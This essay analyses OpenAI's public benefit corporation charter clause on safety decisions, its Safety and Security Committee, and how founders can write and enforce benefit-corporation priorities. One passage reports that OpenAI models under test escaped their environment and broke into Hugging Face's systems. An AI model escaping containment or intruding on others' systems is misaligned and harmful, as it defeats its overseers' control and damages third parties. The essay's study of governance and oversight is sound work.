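OpenAI's charter requires the directors of its public benefit corporation to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The clause took effect on October 28, 2025, and has since provided some evidence of how such a rule works at a large AI company. A nonprofit committee has delayed some of OpenAI's releases, but the company has published too little to show whether the clause itself changed any decision.

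### The structure it replaced

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary was an LLC whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit managed the business and had a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The company could therefore have built AGI and decided not to sell it.

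By late 2024, OpenAI wanted a structure more familiar to investors. It wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors putting in such large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It planned to turn the LLC into a Delaware PBC that would run the business, while a separate nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science.

Critics objected that this would remove the ranking. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, warned that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation created one. The coalition later said that OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit. That was unfair, since the December 2024 plan described "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit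 interest".

The main warning was correct, though, because a plain PBC's directors would only have had to balance the mission against shareholders' money.

### The negotiation

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because both supervise charities and the nonprofit was giving up much of its control. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to help, in this case all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the PBC and receive fair terms, and to prevent investors' interests from diluting the mission.

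In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the two organisations and announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) complained that a petition from its critics contained "serious misconceptions", and stressed that the nonprofit had always controlled the business and would continue to. OpenAI did not thereby answer the point about directors' duties, which stay the same whoever appoints the board.

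Before the talks ended, OpenAI announced that under the PBC's charter, safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". The final rule is stricter because directors may consider *only* the mission, while the earlier wording would have let them consider revenue too. Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation", and the stricter wording was probably one of its results.

Delaware approved the PBC's certificate of incorporation on October 28, 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The safety clause is in Article III, which also states the mission, and the nonprofit can veto changes to that article. No court has ruled on whether Delaware law allows the clause.

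### Which decisions the clause covers

The clause, as set out in the California Attorney General's memorandum, requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers everything that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee do in that role.

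The clause changes little for the committee, whose members act for the nonprofit and already owe their duty to the mission. It matters more to the PBC's board. Directors who wanted to delay a profitable model would otherwise have to weigh the shareholders' loss, but under the clause they must ignore that loss, and they can cite the charter to investors who object.

Delaware's duty to balance governs all other decisions. OpenAI's *Our structure* overstates that duty when it describes the PBC as "required to advance its stated mission".

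OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a September review of the new structure. The table applies the most natural reading of the phrase to several decisions.

| Decision | Rule that probably applies |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon | Mission only |
| Whether to restart training after a security failure | Mission only |
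| Whether to close a safety research team | Unclear, because this is also a staffing decision |
| Whether to sell models to the military | Unclear, because the answer may depend on how the military would use them |
| How to protect teenagers who use a chatbot | Unclear, because the memorandum covers risks to teenagers in a separate commitment |
| Whether to lobby against an AI safety bill | Balance |
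| How much to charge customers | Balance |

Some of the unclear cases have already come up. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. The company has also closed four safety teams in roughly two years, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring. At least some of those closures probably predate the clause.

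The clause does not expressly cover decisions about lobbying, which is a serious omission. A company could help defeat a law requiring safety tests, and its directors could count the money saved as a reason. Not For Private Gain criticized this omission.

Founders who copy OpenAI's approach should define the subjects the clause covers and state who decides doubtful cases. The articles could simply treat any matter as a safety issue if the committee declares it one. This would give the committee a lot of power, but the PBC's directors could otherwise avoid the clause by calling a decision commercial.

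Even a clear definition of "safety and security" would not stop directors from arguing that the sales from an early release serve the mission.

### How the committee can stop a release

Directors who follow the clause and consider only the mission can still misjudge a risk. The Safety and Security Committee provides a separate check. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's.

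The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024. The California Attorney General's memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither document, though it agreed to give the contract to the attorney general.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff test the model and compare the results with the risk thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework. The committee then does its own review and can ask for more data. If it is not satisfied, it can require further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model is below every threshold. If the PBC went ahead anyway, it would presumably break its contract with the nonprofit.

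The committee can go beyond the thresholds only if it knows about a danger, so Kolter may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything the PBC regularly sends its directors, and any extra information on safety and security that the board gets.

The committee's powers are less clear before a release. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it can probably require safeguards during training and internal tests, but the memorandum expressly allows it to halt only releases. A model can cause harm before the company releases it, so founders should also let such a committee stop training, testing and internal use.

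### What the committee has done

The best evidence of the committee's work comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its questions or requests for data had caused a delay on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

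This testimony suggests that the committee does more than approve what managers send it. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee received its authority more than a year before the clause took effect, so either formal request may have been made under the old structure. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority, or the delays may have affected the company too little for them to object.

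*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) concludes that the leading AI companies all resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, despite their different legal structures. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this sweeping claim, but the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed what the delays had cost.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The coalition Not For Private Gain reports that staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June but had advised that stopping them "was not required". It considers OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause. It also asks whether anyone had told the committee about earlier security failures. The answer was still not public in September.

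The incident is better evidence of weak oversight than of a breach of the clause. The clause limits what directors may consider, but employees seem to have made the decisions that have become public. No public evidence shows that the directors weighed revenue against safety, or even that the question reached them.

A rule about directors' reasoning has no effect until somebody asks them to decide. Founders can reduce this problem by listing events that staff must report to the committee within a day, such as a model getting out of its test environment. They could also require the company to suspend the work until the committee allows it to restart.

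After the incident, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. It also slowed some of its training and promised new safeguards, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. The clause should have governed the decision to restart, but OpenAI does not appear to have published what its directors or the committee considered.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could give the committee information that does not come from management. California's attorney general is also investigating the July incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, and may be able to establish what the committee knew.

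The committee may also lack the people it needs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. Under the memorandum, the PBC must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the nonprofit could insist on more help.

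Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain reads this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the nonprofit's duty to supervise. Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, so the remark may be weaker evidence than the coalition thinks, but it is consistent with the nonprofit's hiring.

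### Who sits on the two boards

When the clause took effect, all of the nonprofit's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company wanted to "avoid fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. Shared directors know what is happening in the business and can act quickly. But the nonprofit's power to remove the PBC's directors is a weak threat when most of those who hold it would have to use it against themselves or their colleagues.

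The agreements with the two states required a second nonprofit-only director within a year. In July 2026, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, which increased the overlap between them. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee, but not the PBC's board.

Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, that at least two nonprofit directors not serve on the PBC's board. California's version is less clear. It refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and OpenAI had also written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the nonprofit. Both phrases suggest that an existing director would leave the PBC's board. However, "current" could also mean anyone in office at the deadline, and the *OpenAI Report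 Card*, written by critics of OpenAI, accepts that the company met the requirement.

The choice somewhat increased the overlap between the boards. If one of the original directors had left the PBC's board and nobody had joined, six of the nonprofit's eight directors, or 75%, would have served on both. The actual figure is nine out of 11, or 82%.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a "meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI will soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, and wants people to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A committee member with these views seems more likely than most to support halting a dangerous release, but may not be able to persuade the others.

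Some directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and that the PBC's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence. The clause bars directors from considering their own companies' interests in a safety decision. But a director whose company would benefit from a new model may find it easier to believe that releasing the model benefits humanity.

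The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the PBC. It received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by $1 billion would cost the nonprofit about $260 million. It would also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this bonus could lead the committee to favour speed over caution.

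That worry is reasonable but limited, because a disaster would also hurt the share price and 15 years is long enough to recover from a three-month delay. The nonprofit is a stockholder, so the clause bars directors from considering the value of its stake when they make safety decisions. They could still argue that a richer nonprofit would make more grants that benefit humanity.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". The clause gives that claim some support, since Anthropic's directors must balance the public benefit against other interests, including stockholders', even in decisions about safety. OpenAI compares less well on the independence of the people in charge. Its nonprofit has a large financial stake in the PBC and shares most of its directors with it, while the trustees who can elect most of Anthropic's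 directors have no financial stake in Anthropic.

### The mission report and the planned listing

The memorandum requires the PBC to publish annual mission reports. The PBC had not published the first by early September 2026, and it does not appear to have done so by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it is not late. But without a report, the public has little evidence about the committee beyond Kolter's testimony, which became public only because Musk sued.

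OpenAI also plans to go public. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026. Altman said it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public given "everything happening with safety". He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying that the mission may require choices that do not clearly benefit the business or its investors.

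The postponement is weak evidence that OpenAI put its mission before money, because safety may not have been the real reason for it. The company also had commercial reasons to wait. Ma notes that *The New York Times* had reported in June, before the Hugging Face incident became public, that OpenAI was leaning towards a listing in 2027. A major consideration then was the recent listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had risen at first and then fallen sharply.

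In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December 1, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September, it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

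A stock market listing would make the clause harder to follow. If OpenAI delayed a model, its share price could fall within minutes, and its directors would have to ignore the fall when deciding whether to keep testing. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that both the nonprofit's power over board appointments and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

A listing could also make the clause easier to assess. American securities rules generally require a company to file its charter and its most important contracts with its prospectus. If the committee's contract is among them, investors and the public may learn which decisions need the committee's approval.

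## Showing that directors followed the priority, and suing when they did not

To enforce a priority clause, someone needs evidence that the directors ignored it and a legal right to sue. Benefit corporation statutes don't require anyone to audit a company's report on its public benefit, and they usually don't let the people the company promises to help sue. As of December 2026, no reported decision appears to have ordered a company to pursue its named benefit. Founders can use the articles to fill some of these gaps.

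### What the minutes should record

Board minutes are usually the best evidence of why directors made a decision. In Delaware, a stockholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect them under section 220 of the state's company law before suing. The stockholders in *Drakes Landing* argued that nothing in the record showed MPower's directors balancing anything, but Cook rejected this, partly because the stockholders had never asked for the company's books and records.

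Take the AI company that must choose between releasing a model now and waiting three months for safety tests. Suppose its charter contains the combined clause, which ranks public safety above shareholders' money in release decisions and bars directors from counting revenue as a contribution to safety. A useful minute might read:

> The board compared releasing on March 1 with releasing on June 1. The safety team put the chance of a disaster at 1% for March and 0.2% for June. An outside reviewer put the chances at 0.9% and 0.2%. Waiting would cost about $300 million. The board found that waiting served the Public Benefit materially better, applied the priority clause and chose June 1. Two directors dissented because they expected customers to use a less safe model in the meantime.

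The minute includes the cost even though the cost did not decide the matter. A PBC's board that recorded only the safety estimates would invite the complaint that it never considered the cost. The choice is harder for a company with a clause like OpenAI's, because recording the cost would suggest that the directors considered something the clause excludes.

The board should also record each decision that the clause did not apply. Otherwise, directors could avoid the ranking by calling a new model a routine update, and leave no record of having done so.

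Independent advice strengthens the record. MPower's committee hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and invited other investors to make offers. The stockholders complained that the adviser had not approached obvious candidates such as the student lender Sallie Mae, but they conceded they could not show gross negligence. A board deciding on safety could likewise hire a reviewer who does not report to the chief executive.

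### What benefit reports must contain

Minutes are private, so outsiders depend mainly on the benefit report. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) compares the model legislation's reporting rules with Delaware's. The table shows the main differences.

| | Model legislation | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | At least every two years |
| Who receives it | Shareholders and the public | Stockholders |
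| Yardstick | A standard from an outside body | Standards that the board adopts |
| Main contents | How far the company created its general and specific benefits, and what hindered it | The board's objectives, facts about progress and an assessment of success |
| Compulsory audit | No | No |

Under the model, the company must send shareholders the report within 120 days of the end of the financial year. It must also post the report on its website or, if it has no website, give a free copy to anyone who asks. If the company changes its outside standard or applies it differently from the year before, it must explain why. In West Virginia, the report also covers specific benefits that appear only in the bylaws or in a board decision (West Virginia Code, *Annual benefit report*).

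Illinois has the most useful rule for a company with a ranking. Its boards, like Hawaii's, must include a benefit director, who gives an opinion in each report on whether the other directors met their standard of conduct. In Illinois that standard includes the sentence on priority, so if the articles make the ranking binding, the benefit director should report on whether the board followed it. The benefit director cannot own 5% or more of the company or have worked for it in the previous three years, except as its benefit officer. But shareholders elect the benefit director and can vote to remove one who criticises the board too freely.

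Delaware boards choose their own objectives. An AI company's board could set a goal of publishing ten safety papers, meet it, and report success in the same year the company released a dangerous model. Erik Trojian, then B Lab's director of policy, told Murray that Delaware's rules were weaker than B Lab would have liked. Founders can use the options in section 366(c) to set stricter rules.

None of these rules expressly requires a company to report how often it used its priority clause, so founders should add such a requirement. The report could list each decision in which the public benefit conflicted with the shareholders' financial interests, which one prevailed, and whether any director dissented. A company could delay publishing commercially sensitive details for a year.

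### How many companies report

Murray's study suggests that many early benefit corporations ignored the reporting rules. In July 2014, Murray searched for reports from 123 companies that had become benefit corporations by the end of 2012 in Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii. Of these, 23 were no longer active. Murray found reports from only eight of the remaining 100, having expected between 30 and 60.

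Seventy-six of the active companies had websites, and Murray searched every page of them. Of the 24 without one, two replied to messages, admitting they had produced no report, and the other 22 did not answer. Leaving out those 22 raises the reporting rate only to about 10%.

Some of these companies may have existed only on paper, and others did not know the rules. A representative of one, Farm from a Box, said it was still running a pilot and had no revenue, but the statutes make no exception for such companies. The study is 12 years old, and a large company with a legal department is more likely to comply. Still, the study shows that a reporting duty achieves little if nobody enforces it.

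Murray found that only a few states set a specific penalty for failing to report. Minnesota is stricter than most and revokes the company's status. Joo adds that the model legislation sets no penalty for an inaccurate report either, and that the state has no authority to act against a company that neglects its public benefit.

Joo thinks a public commitment can put some pressure on a company, but agrees with the law professor Michael Dorff that the statutes are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Founders who want more than reinforcement can use the articles to attach a consequence to breaching the duty, such as barring the company from paying dividends while a report is overdue.

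### Who can sue

In states that follow the model, a *benefit enforcement proceeding* is the only way to sue a company or its directors for neglecting the public benefit or breaching their statutory duties. In Illinois, the company can bring one itself. Shareholders, directors, owners of at least 5% of its parent company, and anyone else named in the articles or bylaws can bring one on its behalf. The California Corporations Code has the same list, and the Vermont Statutes' *Right of action* also includes shareholders and directors.

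Directors' right to sue is useful because a director who loses a vote knows what happened in the meeting. The right to name other people who can sue may be even more useful, because without it the intended beneficiaries cannot sue. An AI company cannot sensibly let the whole public sue, but it could name a research institute and promise it the minutes of every release decision.

Founders need to check their state's exact wording on who can sue, because B Lab's model law for legislatures has changed over time. One version does not include directors or people named in the articles among those who can sue. It also requires shareholders to have owned at least 2% of a class of shares at the time of the conduct they are suing over. Some early laws had no special rules on who could sue. According to Lacovara, Maryland's statute and New York's bill left out the model's provisions on this.

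Lacovara's hypothetical helps explain why legislators limit these lawsuits. An ice-cream company with a social mission receives a generous offer from a foreign conglomerate that plans to close the company's factories. Shareholders sue to make the board take the best price, while employees, local chambers of commerce and environmental groups sue to stop the sale. If directors had a duty to consider everyone, and all of these groups could sue to enforce it, the directors might face a lawsuit whatever they did. Ranking the interests makes it safer to let outsiders sue, because the directors know which claim should win.

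Joo's account of Patagonia shows that a precise promise still needs an independent person to enforce it. The company's articles commit it to a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment". In June 2024, it gave 90 customer service workers 72 hours to choose between moving to another city and leaving with severance pay. The workers had no right to bring a benefit enforcement proceeding, and Joo thinks the wording is too vague for even a shareholder to prove a breach.

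Patagonia also promises to give 1% of its annual net revenue to environmental groups, and anyone with the accounts could check whether it did. But according to Joo, only the board and the company's two shareholders can enforce the promise. A trust that the founding family controls owns all the voting stock, and a nonprofit owns the rest.

### Delaware's ownership threshold

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them, whichever is less.

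Suppose a private PBC is worth $965 billion and all its shares have the same value. The 2% minimum for suing is then $19.3 billion of stock, which few investors could afford. If the company listed its shares at the same valuation, $2 million of stock, or about 0.0002% of the company, would be enough. An early employee with $5 million of shares could not sue alone before the listing but could do so the day after.

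The $2 million alternative helps only at listed companies worth more than $100 million, since 2% of a smaller company is worth less than $2 million. At a very large company, a listing gives thousands of shareholders the right to sue the board for neglecting the mission. Investors who think the board cares too much about the mission get the same right, and there may well be more of them.

Delaware has also closed a possible loophole in the minimum. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative lawsuits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, so a small stockholder might have argued that a direct claim for personal harm was exempt. The current text covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

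It is less clear whether the minimum applies to a suit over a priority clause. Section 367 covers actions to enforce the balancing requirement. A stockholder could argue that a suit over the clause seeks to enforce the charter instead, so one share might be enough. The company would answer that the clause only sets out how directors must balance, so the suit still seeks to enforce the balancing requirement.

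A clause that claims to guide the directors' balancing is easier to defend as lawful, but a suit to enforce it is more likely to require plaintiffs who own 2% of the stock. Wording the clause as a separate limit on the board's power could also help avoid that requirement. A court might not accept this, so founders should still make sure that at least one stockholder who cares about the mission owns enough stock to sue.

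One way is to give shares to a nonprofit when the company is young and 2% is cheap. Later share issues will shrink the stake. If the company sells a fifth of itself to new investors in each of three funding rounds, a 2% stake falls to about 1%. The nonprofit would need to start with about 3.9% to still hold 2% after the third round.

### What the first Delaware case adds

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes *Drakes Landing* as the court's first decision on the duties of a PBC's directors. Weil describes Delaware case law on the subject as scarce. The suit shows how hard it is to win a case against a PBC's directors, although it was not about MPower's mission.

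The stockholders who sued held nearly 30% of the common stock, so the ownership minimum was not the problem. Before the deal, holders of more than half the company's stock had written to the board to object and ask for a vote. The company's own lawyer had recommended a vote and the chief executive had agreed, but the committee approved the deal without one.

Cook held that the stockholders had to allege facts showing that section 365(b) did not protect the committee. They had conceded that its members were disinterested, and their complaint dealt only with the price. They first raised the lack of balancing in a later brief, which was too late.

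Section 365(b) does not protect a decision that nobody of sound judgment would approve. Cook equated such a decision with *waste*, a deal in which the company gets nothing for what it gives. MPower received cash it badly needed, so the deal could not be waste.

Cook made one suggestion that could help future plaintiffs. When a PBC changes hands, a court might ask whether the directors balanced the interests within a reasonable range, which is a stricter test for directors than waste. Cook did not have to decide the point, and the suggestion covers only sales of control, so it would not help a stockholder who objected to the early release of an AI model. *Drakes Landing* is also a trial court decision, so it does not bind the Delaware Supreme Court.

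### A suit over an early release

Suppose the AI company is a Delaware PBC and its board votes to release the model in March despite the combined clause. A pension fund with 3% of the shares wants to sue. It first asks for the minutes and the papers the directors received. These contain the safety team's estimates of 1% and 0.2%, and a presentation on the $300 million.

The fund could claim that the directors breached their fiduciary duties, but that claim would probably fail. The directors read the estimates, so they were informed. The company earned $300 million, so the release was not waste. Some directors may own a lot of stock that will rise after the release, but under section 365(c) owning stock does not normally create a conflict of interest by itself.

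If the fund found a real conflict, such as a director who also ran the model's largest customer, the directors could lose the protection of section 365(b). A court might then apply *entire fairness*, Delaware's strictest test, which covers both the process and the terms of a decision. Horton's *Terra Incognita* considers how courts could apply this test to benefit corporations. The test is hard to apply to a release decision because there is no price for a judge to compare with a fair one.

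The stronger claim is that the board broke the charter. The fund would have to prove that the decision concerned a release, that safety and money conflicted, and that the directors did not reasonably believe that releasing in March was about as safe as waiting. The minutes prove the first point, and the estimates are strong evidence for the other two. As in *Jones Apparel*, the fund would not also have to prove carelessness or disloyalty.

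The judge would still defer to the directors on technical questions. If a competent reviewer had told the board that the true figures were 0.21% and 0.2%, the fund would probably lose, even if the safety team disagreed. Because the clause says "reasonably believe", a court can ask whether the directors had a sound basis for their view. If the clause applied only when waiting was safer "in the directors' opinion", the fund would have to show that the directors did not honestly hold that opinion, which is much harder.

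In Illinois, a single share would be enough to bring the case, and a dissenting director could bring it without owning any.

### Whether a ranking makes a breach easier to prove

Ranking the benefit first makes a breach easier to prove when directors have openly chosen money over the benefit. Under a duty to balance, that choice is normally lawful. The table compares how the two rules apply to different kinds of evidence.

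| What the fund can prove | Duty to balance | Combined priority clause |
|---|---|---|
| Directors accepted that waiting was much safer and chose the $300 million | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Directors released early so that the sales could pay for safety research | Probably no breach | Breach, because the clause excludes this reason |
| Directors never looked at the safety estimates | Possible breach | Probable breach |
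| Directors had good evidence that both dates were equally safe | No breach | No breach |

The ranking helps much less when directors hide their reasons. Directors of an ordinary company run a real legal risk only when they admit to putting someone else before the shareholders. Under a priority clause, directors could likewise run that risk only when they admit to putting money before the named benefit. Once they know that they must not write "we chose the money", they may justify an early release by writing that it will help patients or keep customers away from a rival's model.

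Founders can make such excuses easier to test by requiring directors to state their safety reasons before the vote and attach the evidence. A reason without evidence would then look suspicious. The clause could also require the board to wait whenever the safety team advises it to, unless an outside reviewer disagrees in writing. A court would then only need to check whether the written disagreement exists.

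The clarity that Thorelli wants for directors also helps a judge, but only if the benefit is clear. If the benefit were as broad as "the long-term good of humanity", the fund could prove little.

### What a court can order

Suing for damages is a poor way to enforce a public benefit. In Illinois and California, the company does not have to pay damages for failing to create the benefit, and the Massachusetts General Court's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* also limits the company's liability for damages. Illinois directors are not personally liable for the company's failure to pursue or create a benefit. A separate provision protects them from liability for their own actions, but only if they complied with their duties. A director who knowingly violated a binding priority might therefore lose the second protection but would probably keep the first.

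Delaware directors have similar protection under section 365(c). Cook noted that, by default, it would cover even directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, as long as they had no conflict of interest. The section refers to the duty to balance, so it may not protect directors who deliberately break a separate clause in the charter. To remove the doubt, founders can provide that a knowing breach of the clause counts as disloyalty, but good candidates may then refuse to join the board.

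Even without these protections, the pension fund might recover nothing. In a derivative suit, any damages go to the company to make up for its losses, but the early release earned this company $300 million. If the model then caused $20 billion of harm to the public, the victims would have to bring their own claims under other laws.

An order to act or to stop acting is more useful. A court could block a release, tell the board to decide again under the clause, or make the company produce an overdue report. In California, it may also order the company to reimburse the plaintiff's legal expenses if the company broke the statute without justification.

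But courts can be too slow. MPower signed its deal in March 2025, the stockholders sued in August, and the court refused to expedite the case. The court dismissed it in July 2026, 16 months after the deal. The AI company's dispute is about a three-month delay, so an ordinary lawsuit would end long after the model's release.

The articles could require the company to notify a named monitor at least 14 days before releasing any model that its safety team wants to hold back. The monitor, or a stockholder it alerts, could then ask a court for an emergency order before the release. This matters most if the company plans to publish the model for anyone to download, because no court can recall the copies.

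### Where a charity holds control

State attorneys general normally have no role in enforcing a benefit corporation's purpose, but they do if a charity controls the company, because they supervise charities. Lacovara cites the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey as an example of the tension between business and charitable aims. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order that stopped the trust from selling the company, after arguing that a sale would hurt the surrounding community.

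OpenAI's nonprofit owns far more than the 2% it needs to sue the PBC's directors for failing to balance, but it is unlikely to sue while most of its own directors also sit on the PBC's board. An attorney general who thought the nonprofit's directors were neglecting the mission could ask a court to make the nonprofit use its powers. Section 367 would probably not stop such a case, because the case would enforce the duties of the nonprofit's directors, not the PBC's duty to balance.

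This gives the public a representative that most benefit corporations lack, but it is not a reliable substitute for a plaintiff with a right to sue under the charter. An attorney general has many other cases and may not want to confront a large local employer. The office also has to learn of the problem, which is hard if the company publishes little.

Burba would extend the attorney general's role to benefit corporations that no charity controls. People without shares could petition the attorney general, who would take up only the worst cases. Burba would also let some beneficiaries sue if they belonged to a small group, clearly distinct from the general public, with a special interest in the benefit. Outsiders would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than plaintiffs in civil cases usually face, and directors would keep a modified form of the business judgment rule.

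The people who live beside the clothing maker's river might pass the test for suing directly, but nobody could if a company's benefit is meant for all of humanity, because that group is the general public. For most AI companies, Burba's proposal would therefore leave outsiders with only the petition, and the attorney general would need technical advice to judge whether a release was reckless.

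## Keeping the priority from being amended, outvoted or abandoned

Shareholders can end a priority clause by voting to delete it from the articles, give up the company's benefit status, or sell the company to a buyer whose charter has no such clause. They can also leave the clause in place but weaken it by electing directors who interpret it narrowly.

Founders usually lose control of these votes by selling shares. If the clothing maker's founders start with all the stock and sell a fifth of the company to new investors in each of four funding rounds, they end up with 41%. The investors then hold a majority, and in Delaware a majority can remove the clause unless the charter requires a larger vote.

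### How many votes it takes

B Lab's model legislation requires a "minimum status vote" before a company can end its benefit status (including through a merger), change or delete a specific benefit, or sell substantially all its assets outside the normal course of business. The vote needs at least two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote.

Because each class votes separately, the holders of just over a third of one small class can block the change. The clothing maker's founders could keep a veto by holding a separate class of shares worth only 1% of the company.

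The model's two-thirds vote protects the identification of a specific benefit, but the model does not mention a separate sentence that ranks that benefit. Shareholders could argue that the state's ordinary amendment rule, which in many states is a simple majority, applies to the ranking. If that argument succeeded, they could delete the ranking and keep the benefit. Founders can prevent this by stating in the articles that changing the ranking requires the same two-thirds vote.

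Delaware once had similar protection. Its 2013 statute required a 90% vote to become a PBC and a two-thirds vote to stop being one or to change the named benefit. The legislature cut the 90% requirement to two-thirds in 2015 and abolished both requirements in 2020. These changes made it easier for existing companies to become PBCs, but also easier for PBCs to give up that status.

| Change | Model legislation | Delaware, if the charter is silent |
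|---|---|---|
| Delete the named benefit | Two-thirds of each class | Majority of the voting stock |
| Delete only the ranking | Probably the state's ordinary vote for amendments | Majority of the voting stock |
| Give up benefit status | Two-thirds of each class | Majority of the voting stock |
| Merge into an ordinary company | Two-thirds of each class | Majority of the voting stock |
| Elect different directors | The state's ordinary vote for directors | Most votes cast |

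In Delaware, the board must propose an amendment or a merger before the stockholders vote on it. Directors who support the priority can therefore refuse to propose its removal. But stockholders who want to remove it can replace the directors first, so the last row of the table matters as much as the others.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left the form without an announcement. It had incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. A supermajority rule offers little protection when a founder and a few sympathetic investors hold most of the votes, as was probably the case at xAI. The people the company was supposed to benefit had no right to object, and more than a year passed before the change became widely known.

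### Mergers and sales

A buyer can remove a priority without amending anything, by merging the company into one whose charter lacks it. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

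A PBC's directors could have accepted the offer, but they could also have refused it, since *Drakes Landing* frees them from the duty to get the best price. A priority clause that covered sales might have required them to refuse, but only if it was still in force when the offer arrived and a majority of stockholders had not replaced the board.

Delaware courts read vetoes over charter changes literally. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), investors had a right to vote on charter changes that harmed their shares, but the Court of Chancery held that the right did not cover a merger that eliminated those shares. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the charter added the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the investors did have a vote. A protective clause for an AI company should include those words and cover its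 technology as well:

> Without the approval of holders of 80% of the voting stock, the Company shall not, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise, amend or repeal this Article, give up its status as a public benefit corporation, or transfer its most capable models to anyone not bound by an equivalent Article.

The last part matters because a company could keep its charter intact and license its best model to an affiliate that has no priority clause.

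### Supermajorities, vetoes and notice

Delaware lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, such as 80% to amend the priority. Under section 242(b)(4), stockholders need the same vote to remove that requirement, so a bare majority cannot repeal the requirement first and then the priority.

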